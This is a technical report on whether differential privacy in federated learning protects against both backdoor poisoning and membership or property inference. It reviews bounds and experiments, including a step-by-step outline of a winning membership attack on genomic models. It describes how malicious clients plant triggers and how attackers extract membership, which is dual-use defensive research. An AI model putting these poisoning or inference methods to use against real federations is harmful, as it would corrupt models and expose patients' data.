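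Part of the problem is that a single pair of ε and δ describes Gaussian noise only crudely. The same training run satisfies a whole range of pairs, in which a larger δ allows a smaller ε. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes a more informative alternative, the trade-off function, which gives the lowest rate of missed members that any test can achieve at each false-positive rate. A federation that published this curve would let outsiders see how much its noise limits membership inference at the error rates they care about.

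### Later queries and single records

Because of the post-processing property, the same limits apply to a hospital that holds the X-ray classifier's weights and to an outside clinic that can only query the classifier, no matter how often.

The accountant's bound also covers the release of the models from all rounds, so an attacker who stored every broadcast and tracked the loss on a record over time faces the same limit as one who sees only the final model. This is a considerable advantage over defences that mask the confidence scores or reduce overfitting in the finished model. The limit does not apply to the server, which in central DP receives the updates before adding noise.

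Client-level DP also protects single records, because changing one X-ray changes only one hospital's data, and the guarantee covers any change to that data. Xie and colleagues conclude that record-level DP holds with the same ε. This is correct if the client-level definition allows replacing one client's data, but McMahan and colleagues' definition allows only adding or removing a client. Changing an X-ray then takes two steps, removing the hospital and adding it back with the changed data, so group privacy guarantees record-level DP only with 2ε.

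Converting a record-level DP guarantee to a client-level one makes it much weaker. For a phone that contributes 100 messages, record-level DP at ε = 0.1 gives a client-level guarantee of only ε = 10.

### The limit on malicious clients

The same definition limits the effect of an attack on training. Let E be the event that the finished classifier labels an X-ray with a white square "healthy", although it shows pneumonia. Compare a federation without attackers to the same federation with k malicious clients added. Adding the first attacker multiplies the probability of E by at most e^ε, adding the second multiplies it by at most e^ε again, and so on. For δ = 0, the pure-DP case, this gives

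P[E with k attackers] ≤ e^(kε) · P[E without them]

Suppose the classifier would make this mistake in 1 per cent of training runs without any attack. At ε = 0.5, four attackers can raise this to at most e² ≈ 7.4 per cent. This limit holds even if nobody detects the trigger or identifies the attackers.

The limit holds whatever the attackers send. After clipping, every update has a length of at most c, whether it comes from real X-rays, mislabelled ones or numbers an attacker made up. The limit also holds if the attackers cooperate and adapt to each new model.

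However, the factor grows quickly with ε and k. At ε = 3 and k = 2, it is e⁶ ≈ 403, so 1 per cent could rise to 100 per cent without violating the inequality. The bound then gives no guarantee, although the noise may still weaken an actual attack.

With δ above zero, the right-hand side has an extra term:

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The extra term from δ can matter in a small federation. Xie and colleagues simulated 200 clients with δ = 0.0029 and obtained some of their best results at ε ≈ 0.63. For four attackers, the factor e^(kε) is 12.4 and the extra term is about 0.038. The attackers could therefore raise the probability of a mistake from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent, with δ contributing almost 4 percentage points.

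The unit of protection matters even more here than for membership inference. If a malicious hospital poisons 300 X-rays in a federation with record-level DP, k is 300, and at ε = 0.5 the factor is e¹⁵⁰. Client-level DP counts the whole hospital as one unit, so k is 1. However, client-level DP is harder to achieve when the federation has few members.

### Attackers who take part in every round

A privacy budget that relies on random client sampling holds only if attackers are also sampled at random. If an attacker can join every round, the published ε understates the attacker's influence.

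The difference can be very large. With z = 1, a client that takes part in 1,000 rounds gets the same protection as from a single release with z = 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, where the noise is only 3 per cent of the client's maximum influence. For the same noise and number of rounds, with a million clients and 1,000 in each round, the accountant gave ε = 1.28, based on the assumption that any one client would join about once.

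Sun and colleagues' main experiments had an attacker in every round, and group privacy doesn't help under either interpretation of this setup. If the same client attacked each time, the sampling assumption fails. If a different malicious client was sampled each time by chance, about 3.3 per cent of the 3,383 clients, or roughly 112, must have been malicious. Even at ε = 0.1, the group-privacy factor for 112 attackers is e^11.2, or about 73,000. Clipping worked well in these experiments, but we could not have predicted this from the formal guarantee.

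Hospitals normally take part in every round, so the privacy accounting can't assume random sampling. The server has to add enough noise for a client that is always present. The resulting ε also applies to a malicious hospital, but the model is less accurate. In a federation of phones, the server should make sure that a device can't increase its chances of selection, for example by registering under many names, each of which would count as another attacker.

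### Two certificates for the finished model

Xie and colleagues turned these inequalities into two certificates, which are calculations that hold for every attack by up to a certain number of clients.

The first is certified prediction. Because training is random, the same data can produce different models, so Xie and colleagues average the confidence for each class over many possible training runs. Let F_A be the average confidence for the top class and F_B that for the runner-up, both without attackers. For δ = 0, k attackers can lower the first to no less than e^(−kε) · F_A and raise the second to no more than e^(kε) · F_B. The top class stays on top as long as the lower limit is above the upper one, which means

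k < (1 / 2ε) · ln(F_A / F_B)

Suppose that, without an attack, the classifier looks at an X-ray with a white square and assigns 95 per cent confidence to "pneumonia" and 5 per cent to "healthy". At ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.9, so the prediction is safe from two attackers. If the server adds more noise to reach ε = 0.25 and the confidences stay the same, the right-hand side rises to 5.9. But if the extra noise changes the confidences to 70 per cent for "pneumonia" and 30 per cent for "healthy", it falls to 1.7.

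More privacy therefore doesn't always improve certified prediction. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the number of attackers they could certify against was highest at ε ≈ 0.63 for handwritten digits, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for tweets, and fell on either side of these values. On the digits, the best setting certified some predictions against about four attackers among 200 clients, with 97 per cent clean accuracy. But the task was only to distinguish zeros from ones, and a harder task would leave smaller gaps between the classes. The certifiable number of attackers also fell when clients' data differed more, because the model was then less accurate.

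The certificate applies to the averaged prediction, and Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate that average. A real federation would usually train one model, whose prediction could by chance differ from the average. Training many models on the same data also weakens the privacy guarantee. If each model has ε = 0.63, simply adding the values for 1,000 models gives 630. With fewer runs and a confidence level of only 80 per cent, Xie and colleagues certified up to four attackers on CIFAR-10 with a total ε of about 10. A federation would therefore have to give up most of its formal membership protection to calculate this certificate from its private data.

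The second certificate, certified attack inefficacy, limits how well the attackers can achieve their own goal. Let J_0 be their expected loss without an attack, for example the model's error when it should label triggered X-rays "healthy". A low loss means that the backdoor works. With k attackers, and again for δ = 0, the loss J_k satisfies

J_k ≥ e^(−kε) · J_0

At ε = 0.5, four attackers can't reduce the loss below 13.5 per cent of its original value, and reducing it to a tenth would take at least five working together. Stronger privacy always improved this certificate in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

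A limit on the loss can still allow a successful attack. Under the usual loss function, a loss of 4 corresponds to about 2 per cent confidence in "healthy". Reducing the loss to 13.5 per cent of that value, or 0.54, raises the confidence to 58 per cent. In such a case, a federation should check the confidence for each class directly.

The measured losses were close to the certified minimum when there were few attackers. With more attackers, the real attacks did much less damage than the certificate allowed. Better attacks may exist, or the calculation may be too pessimistic. The general rule for group privacy does understate the protection somewhat, because it ignores the shape of the noise. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, mention two improvements. One analyses group privacy for Gaussian noise with random sampling,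 and the other uses the whole range of ε and δ pairs instead of a single pair.

Xie and colleagues also compared client-level with record-level DP on the digits. At ε ≈ 0.4, client-level DP could certify against about five malicious clients, who held roughly 1,250 images in total. Record-level DP could certify against about 12 poisoned images, and only if malicious clients followed the training protocol. Client-level DP therefore covered about a hundred times as many images, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments had different numbers of clients.

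### Why weak DP covers only one threat

Weak DP uses the same algorithm with much less noise. Naseri and colleagues repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment with 2,400 clients, 24 of them in each round. With a clipping threshold of 5, one client can move the average by at most 5/24 ≈ 0.21. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 once to the average, the noise multiplier is

z = 0.025 / 0.21 ≈ 0.12

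The noise is therefore only 0.12 of one client's maximum influence. McMahan and colleagues' privacy calculations used values of 1 and 3.

This hides little from an attacker who knows every other update in a round and wants to know whether a certain client contributed an update of the maximum length. The two possible averages are more than eight standard deviations apart, so an attacker who guesses whichever is closer to the observed average will be wrong less than once in 50,000 rounds. Few real attackers know this much, but DP has to hold even against those who do.

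The published descriptions leave some doubt about the amount of noise. Sun and colleagues call 0.025 the variance in their text but the standard deviation in a figure. If it is the variance, the multiplier is about 0.76. Naseri and colleagues write that the noise is added to each update, in which case averaging would reduce the multiplier to about 0.02. Sun and colleagues chose the amount of noise based on its effect on backdoors and state that privacy was not their goal.

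Weak DP did help against the backdoor. In Naseri and colleagues' version, the backdoor's success rate was 37 per cent with clipping at 5, and adding noise reduced it to 16 per cent. This may be because the noise affects every weight. In a network with a million weights, the noise has a total length of 0.025 · √1,000,000 = 25, about 120 times the largest change that one client can make to the average. Noise of that size may disturb a backdoor that depends on a precise combination of weights. A membership test, however, can avoid nearly all of the noise by measuring only along the direction of the target's update, where the noise is small.

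Weak DP defends against the backdoors researchers have tested it on, but not against membership inference. Clipping without noise gives no DP guarantee, because its output is not random.

### Malicious clients who try to increase leakage

Attackers can combine the two threats by interfering with training to learn more about other clients' records. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, tested such an attack, FedPoisonMIA, in a federation of ten clients with one attacker. On the Texas hospital records, split evenly among the clients, FedPoisonMIA told members from non-members with 89.7 per cent accuracy in its best round under plain averaging. An attacker who only observed the model reached 64.3 per cent in its best round.

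A defence that Mo and colleagues label differential privacy barely helped, with an attack accuracy of 89.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it made no difference, and attack accuracy was 91.3 per cent with and without it. The defence consisted only of Gaussian noise that the server added to the gradients, without clipping or a stated ε. Without clipping, an honest client's gradient can be arbitrarily large compared with the noise, so no client-level guarantee applied, and the results don't show that malicious clients can break one.

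With clipping and sufficient noise, the guarantee still holds under this kind of attack. To see why, we can compare two federations that differ only in the data of one honest client, with the malicious clients following the same strategy in both. This can be any strategy, including one that reacts to every new model. In each round, the honest client can move the average by at most c/m, and the noise has a standard deviation of z · c/m, whatever the attackers send. The attackers learn nothing from their own updates, because they already know them.

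The attackers can still make the honest client's update more revealing. If they increase the model's loss on one of the client's X-rays, the client's next update will contain a stronger correction for that X-ray. But clipping limits the length of the update to c, and the accountant calculates the leakage limit as if every client sent the most revealing update of that length. Malicious clients can therefore bring the real leakage closer to this limit, but not beyond it.

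The argument fails if the attackers control part of the protection. For example, when clients supply the noise, malicious ones can leave out their share or subtract it later. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that DP protects federations from backdoors, but it studies client-side noise, which a server can't enforce. If the privacy budget relies on sampling, the server must also keep secret which honest clients joined a round.

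### Rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduces edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs that look easy but are very unlikely to occur in the training or test data. The paper also proves that, in general, a model that is robust to backdoors must be robust to adversarial examples. Nobody has achieved robustness to adversarial examples in general, so it would be surprising if clipping and noise provided it.

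The DP guarantee from clipping and noise is relative. It limits how much attackers can change the model's behaviour compared with training without them, but it doesn't ensure that the model would have behaved correctly without them. Suppose a certain pattern of pixel changes to an X-ray already fools the honestly trained classifier in every run. An attacker can use that pattern as a trigger without influencing training. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't prevent the misclassification.

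Edge cases are a milder version of the same problem. For example, the honest model might give an X-ray of a patient with a rare chest deformity 55 per cent for "pneumonia" and 45 per cent for "healthy". At ε = 0.5, the condition for certified prediction gives a limit of 0.2 attackers, so the prediction isn't certified against even one. Under the two DP inequalities, applied to the average confidence, a single attacker could raise "healthy" from 45 to as much as 67 per cent. For a common kind of X-ray where "healthy" starts at 1 per cent, the same attacker could raise it to at most 1.6 per cent.

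Weak DP may also work less well against edge-case backdoors than its measured results suggest. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens from the people the attacker had targeted, and training on them helped to repair the model. Hardly any honest clients have inputs similar to an edge case, so training in later rounds does little to counteract the attacker's small, clipped updates. A hospital federation could reduce this risk by including members that treat unusual patients, and by checking the model's confidence on such patients before relying on a certificate.

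## An experiment testing one noise mechanism against backdoors and membership inference

Naseri and colleagues were the first to test differential privacy (DP) in federated learning against both backdoors and white-box membership inference. They tried central DP at the client level and local DP at the record level, where each client clips the gradient of every training example and adds noise as it trains. Later studies have supported some of these 2022 results and challenged others.

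### Backdoors with one attacker in every round

The main backdoor experiment used handwritten digits and 2,400 clients with 100 images each. The server chose 24 clients in each of 300 rounds, and one of the 24 was always malicious. The attacker turned one corner pixel of each of its images from black to white and labelled all the images as zeros.

| Defence | Clipping threshold | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
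|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping only | 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping only | 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Weak DP | 5 | 16% | about 90% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 5, per example | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 5, per example | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 5 | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 3 | 6% | 78% |

The paper gives two different accuracies for local DP at ε = 3.

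Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of DP stop backdoors better than clipping or weak DP. However, their comparison used a threshold of 3 for central DP and 5 for clipping and weak DP. With a threshold of 3, clipping alone reduced the backdoor to 7 per cent and kept accuracy 12 percentage points higher than central DP did. With a threshold of 5, clipping alone left the backdoor at 37 per cent and central DP left it at 38 per cent. On this dataset, the noise that provides the privacy guarantee seems to have done almost nothing against the backdoor.

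Weak DP doesn't fit this pattern. It used the same threshold as central DP at ε = 8 and much less noise, but the backdoor succeeded less than half as often. Each figure is an average over only five runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Noise made more difference on other data. The table shows backdoor success, then accuracy on the main task.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 100 clients | Reddit comments, 51,548 clients | Tweets, 660,120 clients |
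|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 84% | 78–83% / 19% | 95% / 80% |
| Clipping only | 26% / about 84% | 60–70% / 20% | 43% / about 80% |
| Local DP, ε = 1.7 to 2.5 | 10% / 67% | 43–55% / 15% | 20% / 58% |
| Central DP, ε = 1.2 to 2.8 | 8% / 78% | 39–50% / 16% | 15% / 55% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker taught the model to label red cars as cats. Clipping alone and central DP used the same clipping threshold, and the noise added by central DP reduced the backdoor's success rate from 26 to 8 per cent. On Reddit comments, the model predicts the next word, and the attacker wanted it to finish three sentences about London with chosen words. Noise reduced the success rate there by about 20 percentage points, with the threshold again the same for both defences.

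The result for tweets is less useful. The model had to label tweets as positive or negative, so an accuracy of 55 per cent is barely better than guessing. Since the model hardly learned its main task, it may not have learned the backdoor either.

The Reddit result also shows that the stated ε did not limit this attacker. At ε = 1.2, one malicious client should be able to multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 3.3. The backdoor worked at least 39 per cent of the time. For the limit to hold, the model would have had to choose the attacker's words in about 12 per cent of cases without any attack, which is unlikely for an ending such as "people in London are aggressive". The limit probably failed because a malicious client took part in every round, whereas the privacy accounting assumed random sampling.

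### More attackers, and attackers who skip the noise

In a second set of experiments, 100 clients shared the digits and all took part in every round. With ten attackers, central DP at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 67 to 20 per cent, and accuracy fell from 98 to 82 per cent. On CIFAR-10, also with ten attackers, central DP reduced the backdoor's success rate from 58 to 30 per cent. Group privacy can't explain these results, since its bound at ε = 3 still lets ten attackers multiply a probability by up to e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

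Clipping also became less effective as the number of attackers grew. When 50 of the 100 clients were attackers, the backdoor on digits worked 47 per cent of the time with clipping and 42 per cent with weak DP, compared with 98 per cent without a defence.

Local DP's effect on backdoors depends on whether the attackers apply it too. When 30 attackers followed the protocol, it cut the backdoor's success rate on digits from 97 to 35 per cent. When the attackers skipped the clipping and noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. The honest clients had clipped and added noise to their own updates, so the attackers' unrestricted updates had more influence on the average. Accuracy on ordinary digits still fell from 96 to about 76 per cent.

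Attackers can succeed even when they follow the protocol. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested local DP on handwritten digits with 120 clients, 30 of them in each round. Attackers added a trigger, a white square of 8 by 8 pixels, to half of their images. The last column shows backdoor success when the attackers skipped the clipping and noise.

| Malicious clients per round | ε | Attackers follow the protocol | Attackers skip it |
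|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 5 | 41% | 89% |
| 4 of 30 | 5 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 30 | 5 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 30 | 1 | 77% | 99.7% |

Naseri and colleagues' 10 per cent came from a single attacker among 24 clients, with a one-pixel trigger. The number of attackers probably explains much of the difference, since the success rate more than doubled at the same ε when attackers increased from two to six. But Naseri and colleagues measured only 35 per cent with 30 attackers among 100 clients, so the larger trigger or the training settings must matter too. A federation shouldn't rely on the lower figures.

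Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked the same local DP protocol but aimed to make the model inaccurate on all inputs. Their attackers could also do far more damage by skipping the clipping and noise. Neither study tested central DP, where the server does the clipping.

### Membership inference with four clients

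For membership inference, Naseri and colleagues used the attack by Nasr and colleagues, in which a client or the server follows the model through training and examines its gradients. Each of four clients held an equal share of the data. Each cell shows the model's accuracy, then the accuracy of a client's passive and active attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 images | Shopping records | Texas hospital records |
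|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 / 73 / 75% | 84 / 65 / 68% | 56 / 62 / 66% |
| Clipping only | 81 / 72 / 74% | 82 / 64 / 67% | 55 / 62 / 65% |
| Weak DP | 76 / 70 / 71% | 74 / 62 / 65% | 50 / 60 / 61% |
| Local DP, ε = 8.6 | 68 / 52 / 55% | 65 / 58 / 54% | 48 / 56 / 58% |
| Central DP, ε = 5.8 | 69 / 58 / 52% | 70 / 53 / 55% | 45 / 54 / 52% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, central DP reduced the active attack's accuracy from 75 to 52 per cent, while weak DP reduced it only to 71. But the passive attack was still right 58 per cent of the time under central DP, and an active attacker can always choose just to observe, so a fall from 75 to 58 per cent better describes the protection. Central DP lowered the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for weak DP.

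Local DP also protected against attacks by the server. The strongest server attack on CIFAR-100 was right 91 per cent of the time without a defence and at most 58 per cent with local DP. Central DP assumes a trusted server, so there was no server attack to test.

The weak DP in this experiment was much weaker than in the backdoor experiment. With a threshold of 15 and four clients, one client can move the average by up to 3.75. If the server added noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the average, the noise multiplier was about 0.0016, compared with 0.12 in the backdoor experiment on digits. Central DP used 0.8, which is 500 times as much. So little noise unsurprisingly failed to hide anyone, and the result doesn't show how well the version in the backdoor experiment would have done.

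An attack that follows training is a stronger test than queries to the finished model, because the attacker can make the same queries and also has the gradients and earlier versions of the model. A model that resists this attacker should also resist one with less access, as long as the attack uses the extra information well. That may not be true here, because in two of the three datasets the active attack did worse than the passive one under central DP, which suggests that it was poorly adapted to noisy training.

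A partial replication in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) found much less leakage, even without a defence. It ran the server's version of the attack on four clients with digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and the undefended attack's accuracy was at most 54 per cent. Local DP at ε = 3 reduced this to 50, but the model's accuracy fell from 99 to 67 per cent on digits, from 91 to 58 on clothing and from 86 to 69 on CIFAR-10. These tasks have only ten classes, and the undefended models already did well on new images, so learning the tasks probably required less memorisation of individual records. DP reduced leakage, as in the original study, but there was hardly any to remove.

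Bai and colleagues still accepted the main finding in 2026, writing that local and central DP are effective against white-box membership attacks, though often with some loss of accuracy.

### Measured protection and the formal bound

At ε = 5.8, the formal bound allows a membership test to be right up to 99.7 per cent of the time, but the best attack on the model with central DP was right 58 per cent of the time.

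One reason is that DP has to hold against an attacker who knows all the training data except the target's. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, analyse a more realistic attacker, who knows a pool of 2n records and that a random half were used for training. This attacker's uncertainty about the other records helps hide the target. For one mechanism and some datasets, a guarantee of ε = 7.5 against the worst-case attacker corresponds to only ε = 0.1 against this one, who can be right at most 52.5 per cent of the time. The mechanism chooses from a fixed list of options and is much simpler than training a neural network. In their simulations, protection was also worse when the data contained outliers.

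Another reason is probably that central DP protects whole clients, while the experiment tested individual records. One shopping record among tens of thousands normally changes a client's update very little, so noise too weak to hide the client may still hide the record.

The published ε may also be too low. Naseri and colleagues list a noise multiplier of 0.8 for CIFAR-100. If this has its usual meaning and all four clients took part in every round, one round uses about ε = 5.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and 100 rounds use about 130. In that case the model had no meaningful privacy guarantee, and the 58 per cent is only a measured result.

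Average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 16 per cent of members with certainty and labels everyone else "non-member" has an accuracy of 58 per cent. In a federation with 10,000 patients, it would expose 1,600 of them. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, give the extreme example of a procedure that reveals only whether one particular person is in the dataset. Adding more people to the test can make its average leakage arbitrarily small, but that person still has no privacy. They recommend measuring how often an attack identifies the most vulnerable records at a low false-positive rate, whereas Naseri and colleagues measured only average accuracy.

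Other results also suggest that a large ε may not give enough protection. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested a white-box attack on models trained centrally with DP and concluded that DP may protect them only when ε is small enough. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* still found measurable leakage at ε = 200 in a federation trained on genetic data.

### How much comes from reduced overfitting

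Noise makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data, but so do methods that need much less computation. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) compares DP with two of them: dropout, which randomly switches off connections in the network during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The models were trained centrally, and the attackers could only query them. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so guessing gives 0.

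| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new images | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 0.64 |
| Dropout and L2 regularisation | 71.8% | 0.10 |
| DP, ε = 1 | 37.8% | 0.10 |
| DP, ε = 8 | 44.0% | 0.09 |
| DP, ε ≈ 480 | 49.9% | 0.10 |

Dropout and regularisation protected the training data about as well as DP and made the model more accurate. DP gave much the same protection at ε = 1 and at ε ≈ 480, so the formal guarantee can't explain why these attacks failed. A more likely explanation is that the noisy models weren't overfitting. At ε = 8, accuracy was 44 per cent on both training and new images, while the unprotected model scored 98 per cent on its training images and 67 per cent on new ones.

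The same could be true of Naseri and colleagues' federation, where DP also made the models much less accurate. Their results don't separate the two effects. They could have stopped training an undefended model once it reached 69 per cent accuracy, or used dropout to limit overfitting, and then run the same attack. If the attack's accuracy had also fallen to about 58 per cent, the noise would have added little. Early stopping might well have this effect, since Nasr and colleagues found that attackers learn most from late rounds. But Naseri and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout only slightly weakened inference attacks in federated learning.

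Aerni and colleagues found that noise can protect the most vulnerable records better than ordinary methods. They compared five defences without formal guarantees to a carefully tuned version of DP training, all with at least 88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attacks adapted to each defence, the DP model leaked least, although its guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. These models were trained centrally, and DP training clipped the gradient of each record, which limits how much the model can learn from a single unusual image. Local DP also clips each record's gradient in a federation, but central DP clips only the whole update, so an unusual X-ray can still make up a large part of what a hospital sends.

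### Why property inference still worked

Property inference is an attempt to learn a general feature of a client's data, such as whether a hospital treats many tuberculosis patients. Naseri and colleagues tested it on a model that classifies faces by gender. The attacker was a client who used the model updates to try to find out whether another client's photographs showed people of a certain race. Only the attacker and the target had such photographs. The table shows the model's accuracy and the attack's AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

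| Clients | AUC, no defence | AUC, local DP, ε = 10.7 | AUC, central DP, ε = 8.1 | Accuracy, no defence / central DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 90% / 85% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 89% / 83% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 87% / 79% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 81% / 73% |

Local DP failed because it protects individual records. If 100 of a client's photographs share the property, changing one leaves the property just as visible. Group privacy doesn't help, since covering all 100 would multiply ε by 100.

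Central DP protects the client's whole dataset, so with a small enough ε it would also hide the property. This is difficult with few clients, because the average needs 200 times as much noise with five clients as with 1,000. With ten clients and ε = 4.7, the model's accuracy was only 57 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two genders. Accuracy was acceptable at ε = 8.1, but the guarantee then allows one client's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 3,300, which rules out very little.

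Adding clients worked much better than adding noise. With 30 clients, the attack failed even without a defence, because averaging diluted the target's update.

### Whether one model can resist both attacks

Naseri and colleagues did not test the same trained model against both backdoors and membership inference. Their backdoor experiments used 100 or more clients and gave the best results at ε = 3 or below, while their membership inference experiments used four clients, different datasets and ε = 5.8 or 8.6. Looser privacy budgets protected poorly against backdoors. The attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time on digits at ε = 8 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 6, although both of these settings also had looser clipping thresholds than the settings with stricter budgets.

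One model could plausibly resist both attacks in a large federation, because averaging over many clients makes membership inference harder and the server can add enough noise for a small ε without ruining the model. Naseri and colleagues tried the inference attacks on the Reddit data and the attacks failed, but the models didn't converge, so we can learn little about DP from this result.

The expectation is much less secure for four or five hospitals. One malicious hospital among four can move the average by a quarter of the clipping threshold in every round, six times as far as the attacker among 24 clients in the digit experiment. The study does not show whether a backdoor planted with that much influence would survive the noise used in the membership experiment. To find out, researchers could have one hospital plant a backdoor and another run the membership attack on the same model.

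### Whether the protection works in both directions

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues believe that defences against privacy attacks also weaken attacks on the model, but the reverse isn't true. Naseri and colleagues' results mostly fit this view. Central DP weakened both backdoors and membership inference, while clipping alone weakened backdoors but barely affected membership inference.

However, it is too broad as a general rule about privacy defences. Secure aggregation protects clients' updates but makes malicious ones harder to find, MemGuard changes only the confidence scores and leaves any backdoor in place, and local DP helps attackers who skip it. The rule works for central DP largely because the server has to clip updates before adding noise, and clipping alone is effective against backdoors. In the survey's own tests with a small trigger pattern, clipping reduced backdoor success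 on CIFAR-10 from 99 to 13 per cent, and with a little noise added the figure was 17 per cent. On pictures of clothing, clipping reduced it from 94 to 16 per cent, and adding noise lowered it to 7 per cent.

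## What the noise costs in a small genomics federation and in Google's keyboard

Differential privacy reduces accuracy far more for four hospitals than for millions of phones. The noise has to be large enough to hide one protected unit, however many units there are, and averaging then divides that noise by the number of units. Two well-documented cases near opposite ends of this scale are a 2025 exercise in which NIST let the public attack models trained on genetic data, and Google's keyboard for Android.

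### How noise shrinks with the number of units

With noise multiplier z, clipping threshold c, m clients in a round and d weights in the model, the noise vector that central DP adds to the average has a length of about

z · c · √d / m

With a million weights, c = 1 and z = 1, the noise has a length of 1,000 / 4 = 250 for four clients and about 0.15 for 6,500 clients. The average of the clipped updates can't be longer than 1 in either case, so with four clients the noise is at least 250 times as long as the average.

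More rounds help, but slowly. If every update pointed in the same direction, T rounds would multiply the signal by T and independent noise by only √T. With four clients, the signal would take 250² = 62,500 rounds to match the noise, and every round uses more of the privacy budget. The formula also fits NIST's observation that larger models need more noise. For the same clipping threshold, four times as many weights double the length of the noise vector.

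For record-level DP, m is the number of records in a training batch. A hospital with 20,000 X-rays can therefore tolerate the noise from record-level DP even if the federation has only five members, but a hospital with 50 patients who share a rare condition can't, because its batches are too small.

### The soybean federation

NIST (2025) wanted to learn how well clients can protect genetic data by adding noise themselves when they don't trust the central server. The first phase used soybean data, which closely resembles human genetic data but puts no one's privacy at risk. Human data would be very sensitive. *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Mitchell, 2025) cites an estimate that 75 independent genetic variants are enough to identify one person among the world's population.

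Four clients trained neural networks to predict which of four colours a soybean's seed coat would be from 125,767 gene variants. The organisers gave some clients about 50 records and others about 200, and deliberately made their data slightly non-IID. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) explains that DP suits genomic data badly because it works best with few columns and many individuals. A hospital system may have 50 or 100 patients with a given condition and millions of genetic columns for each.

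Each client applied record-level DP itself, with a clipping threshold of 2. The published settings list a "batch divisor" of 15. If this means that each client split its records into 15 batches, even a client with 200 records had only about 13 per batch over which to spread the noise.

NIST required every client except the smallest to reach at least 70 per cent accuracy on its own training data, which limited how small ε could be. The soybean task needed an ε of at least 5, and a harder task with dog breeds needed at least 20. The models weren't especially accurate even without noise.

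### The winning attack

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* describes Gustavo de Carvalho Bertoli's entry, the most successful in the membership inference phase. The attacker is a malicious server that can query each client's model separately. Client 4 helps the server by revealing which records it trained on. For each of 73 challenge records, the server has to name the client that trained on it or answer that none did.

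1. For each client's model, the server trains seven simple classifiers to distinguish two groups of records by the model's outputs. Some of the first group were in the client's training data, and none of the second were. The first group is a poor guide, since only 13 of the 23 such records for client 4 were really members.
2. The server combines the seven resulting scores with the model's loss on the record, which gives eight numbers per record.
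3. It trains another classifier on client 4's records, where it knows the right answers, to turn these eight numbers into a probability of membership.
4. It adjusts this classifier to each of the other clients, using records that it knows to be non-members.
5. It assigns a challenge record to the client with the highest probability, provided that this stands out both for that client and among the clients.

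Such attacks don't require much expertise. NIST highlights a highly successful entry built with the standard version of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI chatbot model.

| | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge records that Bertoli's attack assigned correctly | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Best result of any other attack | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Client 4's members found, at 1% false positives | 46% | 31% | 0% |
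| Accuracy of simulated models on new soybeans | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

Random assignment would get about 26 per cent of the challenge records right. None of the attacks did noticeably better than chance at ε = 10, although the formal bound at that ε would allow an almost perfect attack.

### How much 73 records can show

Bertoli concludes that even a loose budget of ε = 200 disrupts the attack but leaves measurable leakage. The evidence for leakage is reasonably good, since the attack got 28 of 73 records right at that budget, while guessing would get about 19. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

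The evidence that ε = 200 reduced the leakage is weaker. The attack got 39 of 73 records right without DP and 28 at ε = 200. A standard comparison of these two results gives a z-score of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. At ε = 10 the attack got 18 records right. The fall from 39 to 18 has a z-score of about 3.6 and is very unlikely to be chance.

The models with and without DP also used different optimisers and normalisation layers. The usual kind of normalisation layer mixes information between records, so it doesn't work with per-record clipping. Some of the fall from 39 to 28 may come from these differences rather than from the noise.

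The true-positive rates rest on even fewer records. Client 4 had 13 known members and 103 known non-members, so 46 per cent means six members, 31 per cent means four, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent allows one mistake. At ε = 10 the attack found none of the 13 members, which is encouraging, but an attack that finds a fifth of all members would also miss all 13 about one time in 20. Bertoli also trained the final classifier on most of client 4's correct answers before testing it on the rest, and a real attacker would rarely know that much about the client.

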